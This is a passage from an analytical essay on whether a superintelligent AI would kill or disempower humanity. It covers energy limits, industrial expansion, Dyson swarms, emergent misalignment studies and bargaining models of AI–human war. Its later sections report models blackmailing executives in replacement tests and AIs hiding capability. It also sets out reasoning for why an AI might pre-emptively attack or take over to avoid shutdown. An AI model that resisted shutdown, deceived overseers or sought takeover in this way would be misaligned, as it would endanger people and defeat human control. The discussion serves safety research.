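| 0 | 18 | 0.015% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1,150 | 0.9% | 0.6 °C |
| 9 | 9,200 | 7.5% | 4.7 °C |
| 10 | 18,400 | 15% | 9 °C |
| 12 | 74,000 | 60% | 32 °C |
| 14 | 295,000 | 240% | 91 °C |

Between the ninth and tenth doublings, energy use would reach 10 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. The resulting six degrees of warming would wreck harvests across much of the world, but some people could probably survive near the poles. After 12 doublings the average surface temperature would be about 47 °C, and after 14 it would be above the boiling point of water.

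Balbi and Lingam similarly find that a planet like Earth would lose habitable conditions within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, doubling about 14 times. Making machines more efficient would only delay this. If they gave off a tenth as much heat for the same work, the planet would reach the same temperatures a little over three doublings later.

Murphy calculates that if energy use keeps growing at its historical rate of about 2.3 per cent a year, doubling every 30 years, the heat released would bring the oceans to boiling point in just over 400 years. He concludes that growth will stop long before then. That is a sensible conclusion about an economy run by people, who would object to the heat. An indifferent AI would have reason to limit the heat only if it interfered with the AI's own goals. It would interfere somewhat, because power plants turn less of their heat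 into work when their surroundings are hot. A perfect heat engine running from an 800 K source turns 64 per cent of its heat into work when the surroundings are at 15 °C, and 60 per cent when they are at 47 °C. An AI might accept that loss to get more power, even though people could not survive the temperature.

Solar panels on the ground avoid most of this heating because they use energy that would have reached Earth anyway. They add heat only by reflecting less light than the ground they cover. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, panels that reflect 10 per cent of sunlight, on a planet that reflects 30 per cent, add at least 22 watts of heat for every 100 watts they capture.

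But solar panels take up land. If each square metre delivers 40 watts, averaged over day and night, covering all the land on Earth would produce about 6,000 TW. Energy use would reach that level between the eighth and ninth doublings. An AI that relied on solar power would by then have covered all the farmland, so people would starve rather than overheat.

### How fast an automated industry could double

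At the historical rate, ten doublings of output would take three centuries. Industrial expansion run by AI could be much faster, because it would not depend on the number of workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

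He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one holds. From these he calculates how quickly the whole system could produce a second copy of itself if it reinvested everything. In his calculation, robots and computer chips replace the workers, and both are cheap. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

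Binder calculates that an automated economy would double in size every 20 months if it reinvested half its output. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. In an automated economy, building more machines would also add workers.

These figures assume no new technology. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) sets out the method in more detail and tests the effect of harder mining and slow construction. Poorer metal ores barely slow growth. Oil is a tighter limit, because growing the economy to four times its current size would use up most of the reserves. Replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power brings the doubling time closer to two years.

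*The AI industrial explosion part 3* (2026) reduces the doubling time to between four and eight months by choosing the best production methods, past or present. Many of the gains come from dropping things that only human workers need, such as offices. Others come from older methods that used more labour and less machinery, which would make sense again once labour was cheap. Machines would also become flimsier. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so most of its working life would hardly matter.

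The start would be slower, since today's economy has few robots and few spare machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If it then doubled every two years, it would reach 10 per cent of absorbed sunlight about 21 years after full automation began, or after about 13 years if it doubled every year. With solar power alone and a two-year doubling time, panels would cover all the land after about 19 years. These estimates extend his growth rates well beyond his forecasts, but they show that even a steady industrial expansion would need little time.

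The estimate depends heavily on full automation. Robot production, averaged across all types, has recently doubled about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Production of humanoid robots is doubling every six months, but only about 16,000 were made in 2025, and the supply of high-precision gears currently limits production to roughly 500,000 a year. In the discussion under *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, one reader argued that advanced chip factories would delay everything because they are complex and slow to build. The author replied that chips are too small a part of the total for that, but admitted that he had not studied the question in detail.

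Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it. But that is only a little over four doublings, and ruining the planet takes eight or more. An AI that still needed people for that one task would also have a reason to keep them alive. So industrial expansion could lead to extinction only if automation were complete or became complete along the way.

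Another reader asked who would buy all these products. A third suggested imagining that we landed on an alien planet and built automated factories there. The planet's "native critters" might be sitting on useful resources, but the factories could keep doubling whether or not the critters wanted anything they made. The first reader objected that this assumes humans have lost control. As long as people own the machines, their wants do limit what the machines make, apart from arms races and vast ideological projects. We can use the growth rates to estimate how quickly an AI in charge could use up what people need, but not to conclude that growth itself would put an AI in charge.

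### Taking Mercury apart

An industry that grows large enough has to expand beyond Earth to get more energy. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated how long it would take to surround the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson swarm. They were studying whether a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, and needed to know how soon it could get the energy to do so.

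Their plan uses Mercury as raw material. One square kilometre of solar collectors on the surface powers the first machines, which mine rock, launch it into space and turn it into more collectors. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the work speeds up. Under their assumptions, the system turns a third of the sunlight it catches into useful power, a tenth of that power goes into launching material, half the material is usable, and turning rock into a working collector takes five years.

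A rough calculation shows why taking Mercury apart could go so quickly. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so one square kilometre of collector yields about 3 billion watts, of which 300 million go into launches. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 million joules, so this power launches about 33 kilograms a second, or 5 billion kilograms in five years. Half of that material, at Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 3.9 kilograms per square metre, makes about 670 square kilometres of collector. Six five-year rounds of that growth would produce more than enough to cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, which has an area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. In Armstrong and Sandberg's fuller calculation, taking Mercury apart completely takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years.

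They describe their assumptions as conservative, but heat is a problem. thequantummilkman criticises the estimate for this reason in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, and a simple calculation supports the criticism. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If only a tenth of the power goes into launches, the total energy used is ten times that, most of it within four years. If just a tenth of that total turned into heat at the planet, Mercury's surface would need a temperature of about 7,600 K to radiate it away, hotter than the surface of the Sun.

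An AI could partly get round this by using less of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures assume collectors half a millimetre thick, but they think a film 500 times thinner, held up by struts, is more likely. Even if the struts weighed ten times as much as the film, about 2 per cent of the planet would be enough. The AI would still have to work more slowly or find a better way to carry off the heat, so 31 years is better read as the fast end of a range that could run to centuries.

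Mercury's orbit lies inside Earth's, so a complete swarm would catch all the sunlight before it reached Earth, though Armstrong and Sandberg do not discuss the effect on Earth. The collectors multiply so fast that the swarm would go from blocking 1 per cent of Earth's light to blocking all of it in only four or five years.

Whether Earth would freeze, as Soares expects, depends on what the swarm does with its heat. Collectors that absorb sunlight have to radiate most of it away as infrared. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance that radiated all of this heat outwards would have a temperature of about 630 K, and Earth could receive almost as much energy as before. Plants would still die, because most of this infrared has a wavelength of about 4.6 micrometres, and each photon carries about a seventh of the energy of a photon of the red light that plants use, which is too little for photosynthesis.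 There would be no crops whether the planet froze or stayed warm, and any survivors would have to live on stored food or on food they made with some other source of energy.

### Wouldn't machines be better off in space?

A common reply is that the Solar System is so vast that an AI would have no need to bother with Earth. This argument has considerable merit. Space has constant sunlight, unlimited room to get rid of heat, and no people to interfere. The power that would warm Earth by 6 degrees, about 12,000 TW, is one part in 30 billion of what the Sun produces. An AI with large ambitions would eventually do nearly all its work away from Earth.

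An AI expanding into space would probably have to begin on Earth, though, because the mines, power stations and chip factories are here. They already run on 18 TW, and Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury would supply only about a six-thousandth of that. If industry on Earth doubled every one or two years, their swarm of solar panels would need more than a decade to catch up. An AI in a hurry would therefore have a reason to expand on Earth during the years when the damage from each doubling was growing fastest. If it were in no hurry, or found a quicker way to start in space, people might get through this period unharmed.

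Even then, the swarm would take Earth's sunlight, whether or not the AI wanted anything from Earth itself. In response to the point that the Solar System is large, Yudkowsky argues that the AI would lose a little energy by leaving a gap in the swarm for Earth, and that an AI that doesn't care about Earth has no reason to give up even a little. He is right that size alone would not protect people. But the loss is so small that almost any reason to spare people would outweigh it, so his argument holds only if the AI is completely indifferent.

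It also requires the AI to want nearly everything. A swarm that caught 1 per cent of the Sun's light would collect about 200 billion times as much energy as the world uses now. If the collectors were spread evenly, Earth would lose 1 per cent of its sunlight and, by the same formula as for waste heat, cool by at most about 0.6 degrees. People could survive that, so an indifferent AI that stopped there would leave them alive. An AI whose preferences had no limit would go on to collect the other 99 per cent.

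## Preferences that are incompatible with living humans

An indifferent AI might leave people alive if it stopped expanding early enough or found everything it wanted elsewhere. Neither condition would protect people from an AI whose preferences directly conflict with their survival.

### A test for direct conflict

The best outcome by an AI's own preferences might contain no living people who are recognisably themselves. The AI may still be merely indifferent to people, because it may have wanted the land or sunlight they were using. If people did not hinder the AI in any way, an indifferent AI would have no preference between a world with people and one without them, but an AI in direct conflict with people would still prefer the world without them.

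Hating people is different from preferring that they not exist. An AI that hated people might keep them alive to punish them, and an AI could conclude that people should not exist even though it wished them well.

An AI could come to prefer a world without living people because of its goals for Earth or its moral views, because it would rather have an improved version of people, or because it became hostile during training.

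### A preference about Earth

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, has suggested that an AI might care about turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre. The rest of the Solar System would then not make people safer, because no other planet would satisfy that preference. A preference limited to Earth could therefore be worse for people than one that covered the whole galaxy, even though limited preferences are usually safer than unlimited ones.

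This AI's preferences conflict only with people living on Earth, so in principle it could move them elsewhere. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes about 63 million joules. Moving 8.3 billion people, with ten tonnes of living space each, would take at least 5 × 10²¹ joules, or about nine years of world energy use at the present rate. The Sun emits that much in 14 millionths of a second, so an AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors could easily move everyone. But the AI would probably start building over Earth early in its expansion, when that much energy would be a large part of its supply. It would also need a reason to move people, and under the strict version of the test it has none, because it is indifferent to them.

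### A preference for something like people

Language models learn from human writing and human approval, so their preferences may well involve human-like things. But real people may not be the best way to satisfy those preferences. People who liked certain traits in wolves bred pugs, which make better lapdogs than wolves do. Similarly, in the later version of the Mink parable, the chatbot replaces its users with synthetic ones that better satisfy its preferences.

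Soares wrote a bleaker parable in 2023, which Yudkowsky and Soares reprint in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. In it, a text-predicting AI becomes superintelligent, burns everyone for fuel and fills galaxies with "puppet shows". Vaguely human-shaped figures perform dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training, but nobody is watching and the AI has no feelings about the shows.

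Whether such an AI is in direct conflict with people depends on exactly what it wants. Suppose it wants good conversation partners and scores them out of 10, giving its own creations 10 and real people 4. If it wants the highest total score and keeping people takes no resources, it would keep them, because each adds 4 points. If it wants the highest average, it would prefer to be rid of them even then, because adding 8.3 billion real people to a trillion perfect partners would lower the average from 10 to about 9.95.

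An AI could also want living people to be a certain way, such as contented or agreeable. Leaving them alone would not satisfy it, and it might alter their brains until they were content with anything. Perhaps nobody would die, but if the changes erased someone's memories and character, it is hard to say that the person survived. Altering everyone in this way would be an existential catastrophe, but whether it would be extinction depends on whether the altered people would still be human.

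### A moral preference for human absence

Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, describes a superintelligence that decides, out of compassion, that people should not exist. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, at least for humans. The philosopher stipulates that the AI fully respects human values and reasons about ethics better than we do. Its reasoning goes like this:

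1. Conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise, because evolution built them to deceive themselves about it.
2. Suffering matters more than joy. Most people already half believe this, since they think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier.
3. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
4. So it is in the interest of all future conscious beings on Earth not to exist. Humans can't see this because of an "existence bias", an urge to go on living whatever the reasons against it.

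Metzinger does not present this as a prediction, and he accepts that the claim about how much creatures suffer might be false. The AI might even make it false by redesigning human brains so that people's lives went better, which would be another way of replacing people with improved versions.

To rule out every life with any suffering in it, the second step also needs the AI to give avoiding suffering absolute priority over happiness. If suffering merely counted ten times as much as joy, a life with an hour of suffering for every eleven hours of equally intense joy would still be worth living. Metzinger leaves open whether the AI would do this.

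Anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children and do not call for killing anyone. If everyone stopped, humans would still go extinct roughly a century after the last birth. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor interprets the AI as one built to help people think about ethics. People could ignore such an adviser, but Metzinger's AI "decides to act", and Metzinger expects humans to declare war on it. The scenario is a problem for the view that alignment is enough for safety, because the AI follows the values its makers gave it to a conclusion they would reject.

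Other people hold that AIs would be worthy successors to humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked about a takeover that killed everyone: "Is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". They also cite a New York Times report that Larry Page, co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes a website on which effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, express "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

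An AI could pick up a view like this from human writing, or its owner could give it the view on purpose. In the second case the AI would be aligned with its owner, as in the example of the sect and its virus. But someone can think it would not be so bad for AIs to replace us without wanting to kill anyone. An AI with that view would need a further reason to kill people, such as the belief that better minds could use the resources that people consume.

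Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a hastily built superintelligence would probably not be a worthy successor, because it might not be conscious and, even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They would like humanity to build such minds one day, but they object to killing everyone who stands in the way, which they say is what supervillains do.

### Hostility learned in training

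Ordinary training discourages hostility, since a model that threatens its users scores badly. But hostility can appear as a side effect of training on something else. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they gave the finished model a short extra round of training, on code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers.

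Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure, 20 per cent misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Both figures cover every kind of misaligned answer, so the rate of anti-human ones was presumably lower.

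Domingues and colleagues measured anti-human sentiment separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, which included insecure code, wrong mathematics and bad financial advice, and tested them with prompts meant to draw out particular kinds of bad behaviour. If *r* is the share of anti-human answers before fine-tuning and *r′* the share afterwards, the score is

(*r′* − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

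A model that went from 10 to 46 per cent would score 0.4. Six of the models had average scores between 0.24 and 0.46 across the datasets, while the two newest averaged 0.07 and 0.00. Fine-tuning on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect, so the prompts alone did not cause the change.

The score of zero may be misleading because Qwen3.8-27B, the model that received it, has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method could adjust some of its main components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once and relied on other language models to judge the answers.

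Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both among the largest. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size. The data may partly explain the difference, because insecure code was one of the weaker triggers in their tests. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping training early could have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the coding skill.

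Cleaning up the material about AI in a model's initial training, such as stories about evil AI, does not seem to prevent the model from becoming misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose initial training had included different material about AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets, including the models that had behaved best beforehand.

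Many researchers explain emergent misalignment in terms of personas. In the account Jagadeesh and colleagues describe, a model learns to imitate many characters from human writing, and later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. Training on bad behaviour in one area then changes that character, so the model also behaves differently in other areas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes its title from a similar idea.

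Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against this reading in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the model gave less evil answers to the prompts that were less similar to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between dissimilarity and evilness. They found no such pattern when they told an ordinary model to play an evil character. When they rewrote datasets in a different format, for example turning medical advice into code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

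If Li and colleagues are right, fine-tuning has not given these models a stable preference for getting rid of people, because their hostility weakens on subjects further from the training data. The models were also only answering questions, so a model that recommended eradicating humanity had not taken any steps towards it.

The experiments still show that hostile behaviour can arise when nobody wants it. Domingues and colleagues note that other researchers have produced it by rewarding cheating, which is closer to how companies train models than feeding them insecure code. But when Anthropic trained a version of Claude on very flawed tasks, its cheating did not spread into hostile behaviour. Hostility seems to be an occasional result of careless training, and it is unknown whether it would survive the further training that produced a superintelligence.

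### Why a slight preference could decide the matter

None of these preferences would have to be strong, because a superintelligence would gain little by killing people for their resources. Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, and human bodies make up about one part in 12 trillion of Earth's mass.

Let *c* be the share of its attainable resources that the AI would lose by sparing people. Let *h* be the share it would give up to have living people in the world, which is negative if it would give up resources to have none. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and is in no hurry, it spares people when *h* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the share lost by giving up the sunlight, the result depends on *h* as follows.

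| Value the AI puts on living people (*h*) | What it does |
|---|---|
| −10⁻⁸ | Kills them, even if sparing them were free |
| 0 | Kills them for the small gain |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Kills them, because its concern is worth less than the gain |
| 10⁻⁸ | Spares them |

Resources determine the outcome only when *h* is between zero and *c*, which is a very narrow range. Outside it, the outcome depends on whether the AI's preferences about people are on balance for or against them. A preference of 10⁻⁸ would be worth a twentieth of a cent to someone who spends $50,000 a year.

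A tiny preference could therefore lead the AI to save people or to kill them, depending on whether it was for or against them. The AI would act on such a small dislike of people only if the drawbacks of killing them were even smaller, which is plausible once it has complete control but much less so while people can still fight back. It might also keep people alive if they were useful enough to outweigh a weak dislike.

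### Would a superintelligence be moral?

Some philosophers hope that a superintelligence would see that killing everyone is wrong, because if it reasons better than we do about everything else, it should reason better about ethics too. In a summary of the argument written for New Work in Philosophy, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis, though Werner Heisenberg was a striking exception.

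Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. On this view, a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about their conclusions. An AI whose sole final goal is to make paperclips could work out that making them is not worthwhile, but it would normally have no more reason to change its goal than to let someone else change it.

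Humans sometimes change their deepest goals after reflection. Dung replies that our most basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, don't change this way, and that AIs may differ from humans anyway.

A more technical objection, which Dung takes from the philosopher Olle Häggström, combines three views: that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that we can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (the strong form of moral internalism). If all three are true, a superintelligence would know the moral truths and be motivated to act on them.

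In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent towards internalism. The argument needs both views to be true, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

But Dung's main reply is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Strong internalists don't deny that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and feel no pull to follow it. They say that when such a professor calls killing wrong, this isn't a sincere moral judgement. In the same way, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it hadn't meant what it said, which Dung writes "is not comforting."

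Dung's reply succeeds against the claim that a superintelligence must be moral. It is weaker against the claim that one probably would be, because it shows only that a superintelligence could fail to be moral. As evidence about likelihood, Dung cites reinforcement learning, which developers can use to train a system to score well on almost any reward, including pointless ones. This works for video games, but Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

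*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers three ways intelligence might lead to good conduct. An AI might find it useful to behave well, have a lasting disposition to be kind, or value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman conclude that these are either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately bring them about.

Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not keep us alive. Metzinger's AI is moral by its own standards, and he stipulates that it reasons better about morality than we do. Dung mentions the possibility that human extinction would be morally good, and says that in that case we probably ought not to resist. Even if superintelligent minds would agree about ethics, it is a further assumption that the ethics they agreed on would be compatible with our survival.

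### Do language models already understand morality?

Today's systems seem to give this hope some support. Thorstad discusses a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone alive tumours so it can run millions of trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being that superintelligence, and it listed sensible research strategies. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours, it refused and explained that the aim was to save lives. Thorstad cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that such understanding makes language models much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

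This is a good reply to the fear that a superintelligence would misunderstand us, but a weaker one to the fear that it would understand and not care. The o3 results show that a model can know what its developers want and do something else. Rendall and colleagues also point to AIs that knowingly violated their constraints to get a reward.

Emergent misalignment is a clearer illustration because it allows a comparison between two versions of the same model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one version on secure code and another on insecure code, using only 5,400 coding examples. Asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed by someone they trusted, the version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, and the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Most of the models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned did about as well as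 before on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, so they probably still knew that murder is wrong.

Still, GPT-4o's refusal showed more than knowledge, because refusing is behaviour. A model that behaves decently across a huge range of situations has decent preferences in the sense used in this debate, at least within that range. Anyone who dismisses the refusal as mere talk can't treat a fine-tuned model's call to eradicate humanity as proof of hostility, since both are answers to questions and neither model had the power to do what it described.

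The refusal is also poor evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. No test has put a model in a position where it really could disempower humanity and knew it, and a model that behaves well under supervision may not do so without it. A model would also need much more training to become superintelligent, and we can't infer from its good behaviour before that training how it would behave afterwards. Training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of bad code was enough to change how it talked about killing people.

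## Why an AI without hostility might still attack

An AI that wanted to stay switched on and keep its goals, for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom gave, could gain by disabling people even if it didn't dislike them and had no use for their land. People could switch it off, retrain it to want something else, or build a rival to it.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that people's power to override an AI gives it a motive to attack if it is sure that its goal is right and that it is pursuing the goal competently. If it doubted either, it might prefer to let people correct it, since it could learn from their objections.

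An AI has more reason to attack the more likely it is to be shut down and the more likely it is to win. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models human authorities who can either trust an AI or shut it down before it causes trouble. Suppose staying on is worth 1 to the AI and being shut down is worth 0. If it does nothing, people will shut it down with probability *s*, and if it fights, it will win with probability *w*. Doing nothing is worth 1 − *s* and fighting is worth *w*, so it does better by fighting when *w* is greater than 1 − *s*. If it thinks the chance of shutdown is 10 per cent, it needs a better than 90 per cent chance of winning to make fighting worthwhile. If it thinks that chance is 80 per cent, it needs only a better than 20 per cent chance of winning. Signs that an AI might fight also give people a reason to shut it down,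 which gives it more reason to fight.

Companies would often want to shut an AI down for ordinary commercial reasons. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that the law treats an AI as its maker's property. An AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The company would get the benefit of replacing the first AI, but everyone would share the risk that it retaliated.

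Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, also explain why the AI might attack more people than its owner. An AI that killed a chief executive to avoid being shut down would then face the police and perhaps the army. To be safe, it would have to permanently disable everyone who might come to the company's aid.

But an AI could disable people without killing them. Clark notes that it could instead comply, make itself indispensable, or influence whoever holds the power of override. Even an AI that valued human welfare might give little weight to the harm of influencing those people. If 10,000 people held the override and the AI cared equally about the welfare of all 8.3 billion, harm to those 10,000 would count for only about one part in 830,000. Humanity would be alive but disempowered, with an authority that it never effectively used. The threat that people pose is therefore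 a better reason to expect a takeover than to expect extinction, which would also require killing to be easier or safer for the AI than the alternatives.

### What models do when a company plans to replace them

Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which leading models deceived people and tried to preserve themselves when this served a goal in their instructions. In 2025 Anthropic ran a larger set of tests for what it called agentic misalignment, giving models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. The models discovered that the company was about to replace them, or that its plans clashed with their assigned goal. In the best-known scenario, the emails also revealed that the executive responsible was having an affair.

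Many of the models blackmailed the executive, some in most runs. In a more extreme scenario, many took an action that would have led to an executive's death. They very rarely did such things when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a clash of goals, so the circumstances Salib and Goldstein worry about mattered. But the scenarios were contrived and left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, and a model trained on thousands of stories about blackmail may have been reproducing a familiar plot.

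Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models almost never resort to blackmail in these scenarios. Training can evidently prevent the behaviour in tests, but its effect in a real conflict is less clear, because newer models are also better at recognising when they are being tested.

### Why a deal might fail

Fighting is wasteful, so two sides with conflicting goals can usually both gain from a deal. The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard bargaining model of war in 1995, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied it to AIs with roughly human-level power in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025).

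Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing a prize worth 1, such as control of the world's computing power. The AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to humanity, so any split that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* makes the general point that such a deal exists whatever the odds, as long as fighting reduces the payoffs, so we need some other explanation for why wars happen.

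One reason is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose each side expects to lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting. If the AI thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, it won't accept a share smaller than 0.7. If people think the AI's chance is 0.5, they won't offer it more than 0.6. No deal is possible if the AI's estimate of its chance is more than 0.2 higher than people's estimate.

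Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree unusually often about who would win a war. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win, and there has been no past war between humans and AIs to learn from. People may also assume that machines will always be docile. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about rival states, which can count each other's planes and missiles but cannot measure the strength of each other's AI.

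An AI might also hide how capable it is. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows that even a well-aligned AI that values continuing to run may gain by appearing weaker if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. People would then learn little from testing it.

A deal can also fail when both sides agree about the odds but know they will change. Suppose they divide a new prize worth 1 in each of several periods. A war settles the division for good, and the damage takes 0.1 from each side in every period. The AI's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will be 0.95 from the second period on. It could then get 0.85 a period by fighting, so humanity can expect at most 0.15 a period from then on. To avoid war now, the AI could give up at most the whole first prize, because nobody could hold it to a promise to be generous later. If that isn't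 enough, humanity does better by fighting now.

The table shows what the side losing ground could get by fighting immediately and the most it could get from peace. It also covers the reverse case, in which the AI's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.05.

| Who is losing ground | Number of periods | Fighting now | Best possible peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Humanity | 10 | 3.0 | 2.35 |
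| The AI | 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| The AI | 10 | 5.0 | 2.35 |

The AI can offer humanity enough to keep the peace over three periods, but over ten, humanity does better by attacking while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. If the AI could bind itself to give humanity 0.4 in every period, humanity would get 4.0 over the ten periods and the AI would get 6.0, both more than they could expect from war. They fight because no such promise would be credible.

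The opposite case fits an AI whose developer is about to replace it with a newer model. It has to act before it loses its access and influence, so it fights even over three periods. Over ten periods, it would do better by fighting even if its current chance of winning were only 34 per cent. It doesn't need to hate anyone or misjudge the odds.

Some historians think Germany's fear of a rising Russia helped cause the First World War, a hypothesis that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also mentions. In 1981 Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. Goldstein thinks AI could shift power faster than Russia's rise or Iraq's nuclear program might have, because AI abilities sometimes jump suddenly and AIs may increasingly improve themselves.

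Some obvious compromises would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people if they let it improve itself a little. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights in 1967, high ground that would have given a decisive military advantage to whichever side held it.

All this assumes that the AI cares about later periods. An AI that cared only about the current period would never fight for this reason, because it could get the whole current prize by agreement and only 0.5 by fighting. Redwood Research expects many reward-seekers to care only about the task in front of them, and these would have little reason to start a preventive war, far less than an AI with long-term plans would.

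If a war did start, it might be harder to limit than a war between countries. Goldstein argues that countries restrain themselves partly because each has cities and civilians that the other could attack in return. An AI may have neither, its data centres may be inside human cities, and biological weapons would not harm it. He suggests making the two sides more symmetrical by giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or by publishing a list that names a computing cluster people would destroy for each city the AI destroyed. Without such limits, an AI might see no reason to spare civilians during the war. That makes enormous numbers of deaths more likely, but once the AI had won, it would no longer have a military reason to kill the survivors.

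### Deals with AIs and legal rights for them

Salib and Goldstein think that the law could make peace more attractive. In their model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone, with these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

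Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein invented these figures to illustrate a prisoner's dilemma. Other patterns are possible, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

An obvious remedy is a law against deleting AIs. Suppose that under such a law an AI that obeyed got a payoff of 1,500, while people, who could still make it work for them, got 3,500. The AI would obey, because fighting back would get it only 1,000. But this result depends on the exact payoffs. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make the AI obey, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. An AI would also have reason to doubt that the law would last,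 because people would get less by keeping it and could repeal it.

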